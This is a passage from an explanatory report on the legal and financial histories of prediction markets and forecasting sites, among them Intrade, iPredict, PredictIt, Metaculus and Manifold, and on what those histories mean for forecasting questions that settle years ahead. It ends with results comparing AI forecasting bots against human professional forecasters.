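The seller, who was right about the election, lost $200 to the buyer, who was wrong. The seller would have had to earn about 28% a year from the day of the halt to turn $800 into $2,000 by November 2016, and at first couldn't withdraw the money.

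The assumed last price affects the size of the transfer between buyers and sellers, but not its direction. At a last price of P dollars, early settlement moved P dollars a share from sellers to buyers, who would have received nothing if the contract had run to its end. If the Democrats had won, early settlement would instead have moved 10 − P dollars a share from buyers to sellers. Settling at the market price is fair on average if the price is a good estimate of the probability.

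Americans had left the site months earlier, and many of them must have closed their positions at about the same time. A price on an American election set mostly by the remaining foreign customers may have been less accurate than in October.

The buyer in this example had $1,200, which was above Bernstein's threshold, and the seller had $800, which was below the threshold. If the plan went ahead, the buyer would have received $600 in the spring and another $600 by mid-November. If the company had gone into liquidation instead, both might have lost part of their balances as well as their bet.

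### How the American case ended

The CFTC's lawsuit outlasted the business by several years. On July 31, 2015, Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the CFTC on its claims that the companies had offered illegal options and violated the 2005 order (Powell, 2015, *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction*). He rejected the companies' narrow definition of "option" and deferred to the agency's reading of the law, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

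The judge also refused to limit "commodity" to goods that the statute names, such as gold and crude oil, so Intrade's contracts on the weather and economic statistics counted as commodity options. This reasoning might extend to a contract on AI, though he did not have to consider one.

In a separate opinion, Lamberth held the companies in contempt. They had refused to hand over documents, citing Irish data protection law, and had not produced Bernstein to testify.

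He did not rule on the false filings, and the CFTC later dropped that charge. The companies gave up almost $250,000, which went to American customers. On July 5, 2018, Lamberth ordered them to pay a $3 million penalty, citing their "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018). According to the judgment, Americans had illegally traded 5,503 contracts. The CFTC may never have collected much of the penalty, since both companies had begun to wind up in 2015.

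### Regulatory pressure or missing money

Commentators at the time blamed either Intrade's legal troubles or its missing money. Gandel (2013), in *Why Intrade failed*, argued the day after the halt that doubts about Intrade's legality had kept users away and made it less successful than it could have been. Vice's *How the US Killed Intrade* linked the closure to a cash crunch after the lawsuit, but acknowledged that this was "pure speculation". The Economist's *Bet lynched* accused Intrade of taking money from its clients' accounts and concluded that the regulators appeared to have been right all along.

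Regulatory pressure explains why Intrade lost its American customers and probably explains most of the fall in trading. It also helps explain why the site stayed closed after the company said it had found the money to repay its members, because the case was still open and the company named it as an obstacle. It does not explain why members' balances exceeded the cash Intrade held. Lower income might force an exchange to cut staff or close, but Intrade could have paid everyone on the day it closed if it had kept customers' money untouched in separate accounts.

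The missing money explains why the halt came with frozen accounts and a warning about irregularities. The dates also support this explanation. The auditors questioned payments from 2010 and 2011, and those to Delaney himself were almost certainly made before his death in May 2011, at least six months before CFTC staff began their inquiry, so the lawsuit can't have caused them.

But the payments don't fully explain the size or timing of the shortfall. Intrade reported net assets of $1.9 million at the end of 2011, including about $1.4 million that Delaney owed it. Writing off his debt would have left about $500,000. To end up $700,000 short by April 2013, the company must have lost more money in the meantime, or had other assets that it couldn't turn into cash. Its parent's payments, the lost American business and legal fees may each be part of the explanation. The accounts were also unreliable,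 since the directors knew of irregularities in earlier years.

The two causes may also have worked together. If the $700,000 was already missing at the end of 2011, when members had $5.7 million on deposit, the gap was about 12% of their balances, and the company could go on paying withdrawals as long as most people left their money in. In April 2013 a source told Bloomberg that less than $2.5 million was at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Intrade ‘seeks customer support’ for survival plan*. If that was the total of the remaining balances, the same gap had grown to at least 28%. Every American who withdrew a full balance in December left the loss to fewer people. On this reading, the lawsuit set off something like a slow bank run, which exposed an existing shortfall.

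The surviving evidence isn't enough to tell whether Intrade would have filled the gap if the Americans had stayed, or whether the lawsuit led the new directors to look at the books. Bernstein joined the board the month the CFTC sued, and the auditors signed their report ten weeks later. But the auditors had to examine the 2011 accounts anyway, so they might have found the problem without the lawsuit.

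The Economist's praise for the regulators needs some qualification too. The CFTC never accused Intrade of losing customers' money. Lamberth did find that TEN and Intrade had mixed their funds with each other, but he cited this as a reason to treat them as a single business. The stronger argument for the CFTC is that a licensed exchange would have had to keep customers' money separate from its own. The 2005 settlement dealt with which contracts Americans could trade, and its main promises did nothing to protect the money they had deposited.

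## 2014 to 2025: PredictIt and the withdrawn letter

The New Zealand prediction market iPredict closed two years after Intrade froze its customers' accounts, but iPredict said it had enough money to pay everyone. It had run for seven years under Victoria Link, the commercial arm of Victoria University of Wellington. A year before the closure, the university opened a second market, PredictIt, for Americans, under a no-action letter much like Iowa's. In 2022 CFTC staff withdrew that letter and told PredictIt to end all its contracts within about six months, including those on a presidential election more than two years away.

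### iPredict and the money-laundering rules

iPredict's customers traded small sums on New Zealand politics and the economy. Its agreement with the Financial Markets Authority, the country's markets regulator, capped their transactions, but nobody at iPredict checked who they were, as a law against money laundering required. In September 2013 its lawyers applied for an exemption, arguing that the checks would put off people who wanted to open tiny accounts. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2015) gives a timeline of what followed. Within a month the regulator was worrying that one person could get around the deposit limits by opening several accounts. iPredict told officials in 2015 that it knew of three traders with more than one account, two of them by mistake, and that it had banned the third.

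Associate Justice Minister Simon Bridges refused the exemption on September 1, 2015. His main reason was the lack of identity checks, according to a news report reproduced in Kiwiblog's *More on iPredict* (2015). iPredict did lack these checks, but the sums were small. iPredict put the average trader's balance at $41, and Offsetting Behaviour calculated that the hundred richest accounts held just under $200,000 in total.

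iPredict might still have stayed open after the refusal. The regulator had said in June that the site would more or less comply if it identified its traders, and in November an official was surprised that it had decided to close without discussing the decision with anyone. iPredict said that compliance cost too much. That is plausible for a site of its size, since a check costing $5 per trader would have used up an eighth of the average balance.

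iPredict stopped accepting deposits, new customers and new contracts, but the old contracts went on trading, and customers could sell and withdraw. This was a far better ending than Intrade's. It would still have been a poor one for a ten-year question, because the price would have depended on a group of traders that could only shrink. iPredict hoped to move its customers to PredictIt, which already had identity checks.

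### What the 2014 letter allowed

Victoria University had hired an American company, Aristotle International, to check the age and identity of PredictIt's customers. The CFTC (2014) mentioned no other job for Aristotle in its no-action letter of October 29, 2014.

The letter applied only if the market matched the university's description of it. The university said PredictIt would serve teaching and research, make no profit and charge only enough to cover its costs. Three professors and an administrator would run it without pay. Each contract could have up to 5,000 traders, and each trader could put in up to $850, roughly Iowa's 1992 limit of $500 adjusted for inflation. A single contract could hold up to $4.25 million, more than four times Iowa's maximum for one submarket.

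The letter covered political and economic contracts. The political ones would include presidential primaries and elections, vice-presidential nominees and control of Congress. The economic ones would concern the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and only people at participating universities could trade them. Like Iowa's letter, this one did not cover contracts on AI milestones.

The usual cautions about staff letters applied, as they had to the Iowa letter, and staff also reserved the right to withdraw this one "in its discretion".

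The limit of 5,000 traders caused particular trouble for long contracts. Someone who bought a single share two years before an election and never came back still took up a place. Once the places were full, nobody new could enter, and existing traders had fewer people to sell to. Aristotle's counsel raised this with the staff in 2017, according to the university's lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*. A ten-year contract would have had far more time to fill up with absent holders.

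### The withdrawal of August 2022

The staff withdrew the letter on August 4, 2022. A ten-year contract opened on the day they granted it would still have had more than two years to run.

The CFTC (2022) listed nine conditions from the 2014 letter and then explained in one sentence that the university "has not operated its market in compliance with the terms". PredictIt could not list new contracts. Existing contracts that met all the conditions had to end by 11:59 p.m. eastern time on February 15, 2023. Contracts that broke the conditions did not get this grace period.

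PredictIt told customers that their money was safe but that it had not decided what to do about markets due to end after the deadline, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2022). The staff had not specified a price for closing those markets. PredictIt could have paid out at the last traded price, as Intrade did, or refunded what traders had paid.

The appeals court later quoted prices from July 2023, when shares in Joe Biden as the 2024 Democratic nominee traded at 66 cents and shares in Donald Trump as the Republican nominee at 56 cents. If the markets had closed at those prices, Biden's backers would have received 66 cents for shares that became worthless when he left the race. Trump's backers would have missed out on another 44 cents a share, because he won the nomination.

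The threat of closure also affects prices while a market is still open. Suppose traders think an event has a 60% chance of happening, but also see a 50% chance that PredictIt will close first and pay out at about 40 cents, after a rush to sell. A Yes share is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 cents. The price drops by ten cents although nobody has learned anything about the event. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit showed that the order had in fact distorted the market and led to "a significant withdrawal of funds".

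### The CFTC's reasons and the university's answer

CFTC staff put their reasons in writing on March 2, 2023, seven months after the withdrawal and during the lawsuit. They said they had told the university most of these reasons at a meeting in June 2022. The new letter (CFTC, 2023) replaced the withdrawal with a "preliminary" finding that the 2014 letter was void.

The main complaint was that Aristotle, a for-profit company, was operating the market. The university had told the CFTC in 2021 that Aristotle provided the website and trading software, wrote the questions, settled the contracts and handled disputes. Nightingale and Barker answer that the university had never hidden this. They say that CFTC staff sent Aristotle's lawyers twelve detailed questions about the business in May 2017, and that the university then described Aristotle's growing role in several letters and meetings. They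 say the university had to outsource most of the work because interest in PredictIt surged when Trump entered presidential politics. The number of funded accounts rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to 43,000 in 2019.

The staff have the stronger argument about the terms. The university had promised that its professors would run the market, and telling the staff about a change is not the same as getting their permission. But the staff knew the main facts for about five years and let the market continue, so six months' notice is hard to justify.

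The complaints about money look weaker. A subsidiary of the university received $2,000 a month from customers' fees, which the university described as the cost of its oversight. PredictIt charged 10% of traders' profits and 5% of withdrawals. Staff thought this would bring in far more than a small market needed, but gave no figures. According to the university's lawyers, Aristotle had told the staff that PredictIt lost more than $1 million from 2014 to 2016, and by 2023 its expenses since opening still exceeded its revenue.

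Staff also said that PredictIt had listed many contracts outside the permitted subjects. Their examples included the number of Ebola cases in the United States, the number of tweets Trump would post in a week, the extradition of a man accused of poaching a lion, and NASA's estimate of global temperature change. The NASA contract is the closest to an AI question because it depends on a technical measurement rather than a vote.

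The letter listed 17 contracts out of 6,829, or 0.25%, as the university's lawyers point out, but the staff offered those 17 only as examples. The lawyers' own account shows that 14 of PredictIt's first 33 contracts had nothing to do with elections. If the narrow reading of the 2014 letter is correct, the share of contracts outside its terms is much higher than 0.25%.

The better defense is that the staff changed their reading of the letter. In November 2014 the division's chief counsel wrote that it "allows some flexibility" on political contracts and objected only to the Ebola question, which PredictIt closed at once. In 2020, a new director said that contracts had to relate closely to a particular election. According to the university's lawyers, another director suggested in 2022 that only the results of American elections might qualify. PredictIt received nothing in writing about the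 later changes, so its operators could not have known in 2015 which contracts would count against them in 2023.

The university and Aristotle had asked several times to keep certain contracts open until they expired after the 2024 elections. Staff refused because they expected more violations and did not want to spend nearly two more years checking for them. Staff wrote that the university or Aristotle could compensate traders who lost money.

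The plaintiffs later argued that none of these reasons was the real one. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2025), they alleged that other institutions were citing PredictIt in their own requests to offer political contracts, and that this had become a political problem for the CFTC's leaders. The case settled before the allegation went to trial.

### Clarke v. CFTC

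In September 2022, seven traders, Aristotle, a company called Predict It, Inc. and several academics sued in a federal court in Texas. Victoria University did not sue. The plaintiffs argued that the staff had not properly explained its decision and had taken away a license without following the steps the law requires. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the market open while the case continued.

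Three months later the court had not ruled on the request and the deadline was approaching, so the plaintiffs treated the delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On January 26, 2023, twenty days before the contracts had to end, the Fifth Circuit barred the CFTC from enforcing the deadline during the appeal.

On July 21, the court ruled for the plaintiffs by two votes to one. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Kyle Duncan (2023) first had to decide whether a court could hear the case. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets people challenge a "final agency action", and the CFTC said that a staff letter did not qualify.

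Duncan first considered whether the letter was an "action". Under the act, granting or refusing a license is an action, and a license includes any "form of permission". The university had asked for permission to run an unregistered market, and staff had written that they "would allow" its changes to the Iowa model. Duncan concluded that the letter was a license, regardless of what staff had called it.

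He then found that the staff's decision was "final". Nobody inside the CFTC could hear an appeal against it, so the agency had finished deciding. The decision also had legal consequences, because a CFTC regulation says that the recipient of a no-action letter "may rely" on it. The CFTC had argued that PredictIt was free to carry on with or without a letter. That is true in one sense, because only the commissioners can bring an enforcement case, but few businesses would keep taking customers' money after the staff had told them to stop.

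The CFTC also objected that under its regulation only the university could rely on the letter, so only the university could sue. Duncan replied that the act allows a suit by anyone harmed by an agency's action. This part of the ruling matters for long contracts because it lets people who hold them sue to defend the market even if its operator gives up.

Duncan then found that the withdrawal was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the act's term for a decision without adequate reasons. The August 2022 letter did not identify the terms that the university had broken, or explain why all the contracts had to end so soon.

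He ruled that the March 2023 letter did not fix this, because the staff had sent it after the hearing and in breach of the January order. He also found the letter itself inadequate. The act generally requires an agency to give a license holder a chance to correct its violations, and the staff had offered the university only a chance to object. They had also failed to explain properly why existing contracts couldn't run until they ended naturally. Traders had no other remedy, because they generally cannot sue the federal government for damages.

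Duncan's opinion is a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it settled only what the plaintiffs were likely to prove. Judge James Ho, who voted with Duncan, stressed this limit. He acknowledged that the plaintiffs' argument conflicted with other appeals courts' decisions, but said the panel did not need to settle the point yet.

### The case against the ruling

Judge James Graves dissented. He argued that permission means formal consent, and that a promise by staff not to recommend a lawsuit does not amount to that. The staff had told the university that they could change their minds and did not speak for the commissioners. Graves had found no case in which a court treated a no-action letter as final agency action, and he did not want his court to be the first to do so.

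*Court to CFTC* (Kumar, Molesworth and colleagues, 2023) lists the Second, Third and Seventh Circuits as courts that had ruled the other way. Some of the older cases differ from PredictIt's. In the Seventh Circuit case, for example, outsiders asked a court to overturn a letter that another federal agency had granted. Duncan used this difference to reject the CFTC's claim that courts should leave such letters to the agency, but the difference doesn't rebut Graves's point about what the staff had promised.

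Connor Raso, a lawyer at the body that oversees American company auditors, raises the more practical objection in Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*. He argues that, under the ruling, staff could grant permission in an informal letter, but only the full agency could withdraw it, after a formal procedure. Officials who want less regulation would then have a reason to issue letters that their successors would struggle to cancel. Other agencies would protect themselves by ending their letter programs, requiring recipients to accept the risk of relying on a letter, or writing shorter letters with less reasoning for a court to examine. Businesses would lose a cheap way to find out what regulators will allow.

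Raso overstates the ratchet a little, because Duncan did not say that only the commissioners could withdraw a letter. He objected that the withdrawal came without reasons or a chance to comply, and staff could provide both. Duncan responded to the worry that agencies would stop issuing letters by saying that giving reasons is part of what makes an agency's decisions legitimate.

CFTC staff are still issuing no-action letters. Dechert lists three sent to event-contract exchanges or their clearing houses on a single day in December 2025, including one that excused Aristotle's new exchange from rules on reporting swaps. This counts against Raso's prediction that the letters would become scarce, but it is what he expected from an agency whose leaders favor lighter regulation. The harder test of his prediction will come when a less friendly CFTC decides whether to grant new letters, knowing it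 may not be able to withdraw them easily.

### The settlement of July 2025

The injunction kept PredictIt open, but the case had to go back to Texas for a final decision. In January 2024 the court there transferred the case to Washington at the CFTC's request, according to McKool Smith's *5th Circ. Venue Transfer Cases Highlight Mandamus Limits* (2024). The Fifth Circuit told the Texas court to ask for it back. The judge in Washington, who was about to hear Kalshi's challenge to the CFTC over election contracts, returned it in May (600 Camp's *CFTC Case Returns to Texas* (2024)).

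The parties settled after the leadership of the CFTC changed. On July 14, 2025, the CFTC's staff amended the letter that they had spent three years trying to cancel:

| | 2014 letter | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Victoria University | The Prediction Market Research Consortium, an American nonprofit, once the university hands over |
| Who chooses contracts | Not specified, but unpaid faculty oversee the market | A board of academics, who may receive pay |
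| Aristotle's role | Identity checks | Day-to-day operation, under contract |
| Traders per contract | 5,000 | No limit |
| Stake per trader in a contract | $850 | $3,500, rising with the federal limit on campaign donations |
| Political subjects | Elections, nominees and control of Congress | Also appointments, laws, regulations, non-criminal court rulings and international agreements not involving war |

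Most of the changes permit what staff had treated as violations in 2023. Without the trader limit, absent holders can also no longer fill up long contracts. PredictIt could now list a contract on whether Congress will pass an AI safety law before 2036, but still not one on whether an AI system will do something by then, unless staff accept that as a political question.

The Texas court entered final judgment on July 22. PredictIt (2025) said that the judgment declared the CFTC's earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred future ones based on the market's "current structure and features". That protection is much stronger than the original letter, which staff could withdraw at will. The judgment also ended the case before another appeals court or the Supreme Court could decide whether Duncan was right about no-action letters in general. A platform with its own letter can rely on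 his reasoning in the Fifth Circuit's three states, but would probably find it harder to win elsewhere.

Even PredictIt's protection depends on the market staying roughly as it is, and the market's troubles came from expanding beyond the arrangement that CFTC staff approved in 2014. Over ten years, the consortium might want a new operator, new fees or new kinds of question, and each change could give the CFTC another reason to act. The consortium also can't pass on the letter if it sells or transfers the market. If it ran out of money in 2031, a successor would need new permission before taking over contracts due in 2036.

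### PredictIt without a license of its own

Aristotle had meanwhile been seeking more secure permission. On September 5, 2025, the CFTC licensed it to run an exchange and a clearing house, almost four years after it applied (Bloomberg Government, *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange*, 2025). The licenses belonged to two new Aristotle companies, and PredictIt continued to operate under its letter. That month, Aristotle's chief executive told customers to expect new products in October (James, *'Cadillac' PredictIt Rejoins Prediction Market Fray, Promises New Markets*, 2025).

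Six months later Aristotle sold both companies to Underdog, a fantasy-sports business that wanted to list its own sports contracts. The sale did not include PredictIt. In AlienWP's *Underdog exits sports betting and buys licensed exchange to enter prediction markets*, a PredictIt spokeswoman said its ownership and operations were unchanged and it would continue as usual.

By late 2026, PredictIt was therefore an academic market operating under a staff letter, with a court judgment in its favor but no license. Researchers still study its prices. *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, published in October by the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2026), uses PredictIt to study what keeps traders from correcting mispriced contracts.

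Bloomberg Government's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026), which reported the sale to Underdog, said that Aristotle "will retain control" of PredictIt. The 2025 amendment allows Aristotle to run the market day to day, but CFTC staff expected the consortium's academics to choose the contracts after the handover. If Aristotle chooses them in practice, the CFTC could again complain that a for-profit company has taken over an academic market.

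## 2015 to 2026: forecasting sites without cash stakes

Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has never needed permission to take bets because its users stake no money. PredictIt, where users do bet money, spent three years in court defending its permission. Sites without cash stakes are much more likely to close because they lose funding, staff or users than because of a legal dispute over betting.

### Why regulators mostly leave these sites alone

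The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures, options and swaps, in which one side can end up owing the other money. A Metaculus user who enters 60% on a question owes no money, whatever the outcome. Tournament prizes don't change this, because a sponsor funds them and forecasters who do badly lose no money.

Gambling law usually gives the same result. Most American states define gambling as requiring a stake, chance and a prize, so an activity that lacks one generally falls outside the definition. Metaculus tournaments have prizes but no stakes. Manifold sells its play money, called mana, but users can't turn their winnings into cash.

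Play money gives a site only partial legal protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled in *Kater v. Churchill Downs* that an online casino's virtual chips were a "thing of value" under Washington State law because players needed them to keep playing, even though they couldn't cash them out. A site that sells its own currency therefore runs a legal risk that Metaculus avoids.

Staying outside these laws also means giving up the usual income. PredictIt took a share of its traders' profits, but a site without stakes has no such profits to share. A site without stakes is also easy to close, because its owner could shut it down at any time without owing users anything, whereas Intrade's directors spent months finding the money to repay members.

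### Metaculus and its customers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and several colleagues founded Metaculus, and by September 2022 its users had made more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. That month Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation. Such a company may make a profit for its owners, but its directors must weigh the owners' returns against a public purpose stated in its charter. Metaculus committed to helping forecasters and forecasting research develop, informing organizations that serve the public, and giving the public more access to forecasts. It promised to report on all three every year.

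None of these commitments requires Metaculus to keep a question open until 2036, to resolve it, or to pass it to another host if the company closes. The commitment to public access partly protects the record of forecasts, but only while the company exists.

Metaculus earns money by running tournaments for clients, hosting private copies of the site and hiring out its "Pro Forecasters", a paid group from the top 2% of its users. Metaculus (2025) describes some of this work. Eight Pros gave regular forecasts on respiratory diseases to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The investment firm Bridgewater held a $25,000 contest on the site, partly to find recruits, and more than 17,000 people registered. Neither client needed a forecast that settles in 2036, and few clients seem likely to pay for one.

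Metaculus is still busy in late 2026. Its autumn tournament, the Metaculus Cup, runs from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027, with $5,000 in prizes. It offers another $2,500 if the community's combined forecast beats that of a guest, the Spanish journalist Kiko Llaneras (Metaculus, 2026).

The number of people who enter the Metaculus Cup has grown much faster than the number who answer most of its questions. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), entrants rose from 551 in summer 2025 to 1,130 in spring 2026, while those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions rose from 51 to 54. A ten-year question depends mostly on that smaller group, because Metaculus withdraws forecasts that aren't renewed.

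### What the open code preserves

Turan (2024), the new chief executive of Metaculus, announced in June 2024 that the company would publish its code so that outsiders could inspect and improve it. Staff had not published it earlier, partly because they feared that some forecasters would game the scoring. Turan also said that Metaculus might still sell private products to businesses, since it needed revenue.

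Metaculus released its source code on October 7, 2024, after a complete rewrite of the site. It promised a hoodie to anyone who made a significant contribution (christian, 2024, *Metaculus Is Open Source*). By early 2025, a third of code contributors came from outside the company, and a dozen organizations had made their own copies of the code.

If Metaculus closed in 2031, somebody else could set up a working site with the same features, but it would start out empty because the code doesn't contain the forecasts, comments and scores. The new operator would also have no authority to resolve the old questions. Besides the code, the operator would need a copy of the data and the agreement of the forecasters. A commenter on Turan's post, who worked on other open-source forecasting tools, doubted that many people would manage even to set up the site, because large web applications are hard for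 outsiders to run.

### Good Judgment Open and the three hosts of INFER

Good Judgment Open also dates from 2015. It grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that won a forecasting competition sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The team called its best forecasters "superforecasters". The company Good Judgment now sells their forecasts and uses the free public site to find new superforecasters.

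This gives the site a steadier reason to keep running than a grant does, at least while clients want to buy human forecasts. The public site was still running in 2025, and the company was still serving clients when Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared in July 2026, so the site is probably still open.

Another site has survived by changing hosts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened CSET-Foretell in 2020 for questions about technology and security, including AI. The site then moved to a University of Maryland laboratory, which renamed it INFER. It later moved to RAND, a policy research organization, which now calls it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed it among the platforms that supply questions for the institute's benchmark.

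INFER would not appear in a count of closures, but a ten-year question opened at Georgetown in 2020 would already have needed two changes of resolver, with four years still to go. Each new host would have had to take on a commitment made by another organization.

### Manifold's changes of rules

Manifold used to sell mana at a fixed rate of 100 to the dollar. Users could give mana to charity at the same rate, and Manifold paid the charity in real money. In spring 2024 Manifold cut mana's value by 90%, to 1,000 per dollar. A trader with 10,000 mana could then give only $10 to charity instead of $100.

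Manifold's cut in the value of mana didn't change any probabilities, because every stake and payout on a question shrank in proportion. But it hurt people who had tied up mana in distant questions, since they would receive a tenth of the value they had expected. Manifold could change what mana was worth without asking a regulator or its traders, whereas a trader on a licensed exchange can count on a winning contract paying a dollar.

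In September 2024 Manifold added markets with cash prizes. It relied on American sweepstakes law, which lets companies award prizes by chance if people can enter without paying. Traders on these markets used a second currency, redeemable for dollars. Manifold closed the sweepstakes markets in early 2025. Later that year several states, including California, banned online casinos that used the same legal device, so Manifold would probably have faced more legal trouble if it had continued.

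Manifold went back to play money and was still running in 2026. In one of its markets that year, *What percent of the top 5 human average score*, traders bet on how the best AI system in a Metaculus tournament will score against the average of the five best humans. By May, 15 people had traded about 14,000 mana on it, worth about $14 at the 2024 rate. They gave the AI system about a 28% chance of beating that average.

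Manifold resolves that market by copying Metaculus's resolution. This saves work, but the market could be left without a resolver if Metaculus closes.

### A century of questions from the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid Metaculus to ask how 30 measures of human progress from the statistics site Our World in Data would change over the next century. Forecasters predicted values for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Several of the measures were about AI, including the computing power used in the largest training run and annual investment in AI companies.

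According to Metaculus, the public tournament offered $8,000 for accurate one-year forecasts and another $8,000 for three-year forecasts. For the three later dates, it awarded $4,000 in total for comments. Paying for comments was sensible because nobody could judge the accuracy of those forecasts for at least ten years, but it left forecasters with no financial reason to get the 2052 figure right. The public questions drew an average of 19 forecasters each, and about 20 Pros also worked on 20 of the 30 measures.

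FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned that week. FTX's new managers later asked recipients of its donations to return them, so a grantee could be pressed to repay money it had already spent.

Metaculus published its findings and left the public tournament open at its own expense, so the questions survived. But someone still has to look up 30 figures in 2032, 2052 and 2122, and the prizes covered only the first three years. Metaculus has since hosted long-dated questions with no prize money, including the 56 in *AGI Outcomes* (2023) on what artificial general intelligence might mean for humanity over the next century.

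### Grants from Open Philanthropy

Metaculus's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provides much of its money. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus:

| Grant | Program | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecasting Tournament | Forecasting | $100,000 |
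| Platform Development (May 2022) | Forecasting | $5,500,000 |
| Platform Development (April 2023) | Forecasting | $3,000,000 |
| Platform Development (April 2024) | Forecasting | $2,750,000 |
| Forecasting Tournaments | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | $532,400 |

The grants total about $11.9 million. The largest was meant to provide better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and engineered pathogens, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022). A platform grant two years later was half that size.

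On March 30, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI risk. Metaculus can still apply for these, but it can no longer rely on the program that paid for most of its development. Only the last grant in the table, less than 5% of the total, came through the AI program. Coefficient Giving will keep the Forecasting Fund's page online only until the end of 2026.

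### The argument over funding

These sites were funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Some people in the movement think the funding should have stopped earlier. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on its forum, puts the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. The writer was the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, and so would gain status if forecasting proved useful.

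The post argues that nobody can point to decisions that forecasting has clearly improved. In other causes the movement supports, campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved. The writer argues that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay for answers to important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools. On this view, forecasting survives because the movement's members enjoy it.

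Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"* and declared his interest. He says the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised American national security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details. His clearest public example is a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and data projects, whose effects are also hard to measure.

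Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check most of this, and the public example is of a funder taking advice from a group it funds. A commenter added that influencing a decision isn't the same as improving it. Rosenberg himself admits the impact has fallen far short of his hopes.

His defense also gives little support to crowd sites. He argues that prediction markets give people poor incentives to make long-range forecasts, and that ordinary platforms don't attract the experts whom governments listen to. He prefers to pay experts and proven forecasters directly. A funder convinced by these arguments might support his institute but stop funding Metaculus.

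The demand for tangible results is fair for a tournament on next year's elections but less fair for a question that settles in 2036, because no one will know until then who was right. A long-dated question could still prove useful earlier if someone changed a plan because of the forecast, and the critic can reasonably ask for examples.

### Bots against the Pros

A newer difficulty is that AI systems can now forecast about as well as the sites' best users. Metaculus compares the two in a tournament series called FutureEval. Developers enter bots, which use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. A team of ten Pros answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers.

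According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in spring 2026, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 used to compare them with the Pros didn't affect the choice. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus then compared the teams with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. Equal forecasts score zero. If the bots gave the actual outcome 41% and the Pros gave it 50%, the bots would score about −20.

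| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring score had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by wider margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time.

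About a hundred questions are too few to tell the teams apart, so this result doesn't prove that they are equal. The best individual Pros still have a small lead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

### ForecastBench and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the difference. On questions taken from forecasting platforms, it was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

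The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, emphasizes this limitation. It also objects that those forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier trials found that teams do better. It adds that a sports database could settle one of the questions taken from forecasting platforms, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and that such questions are unlike the novel problems decision-makers bring to it.

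FutureEval has weakened the first complaint, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every round by a large margin. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results, and that finding no longer held.

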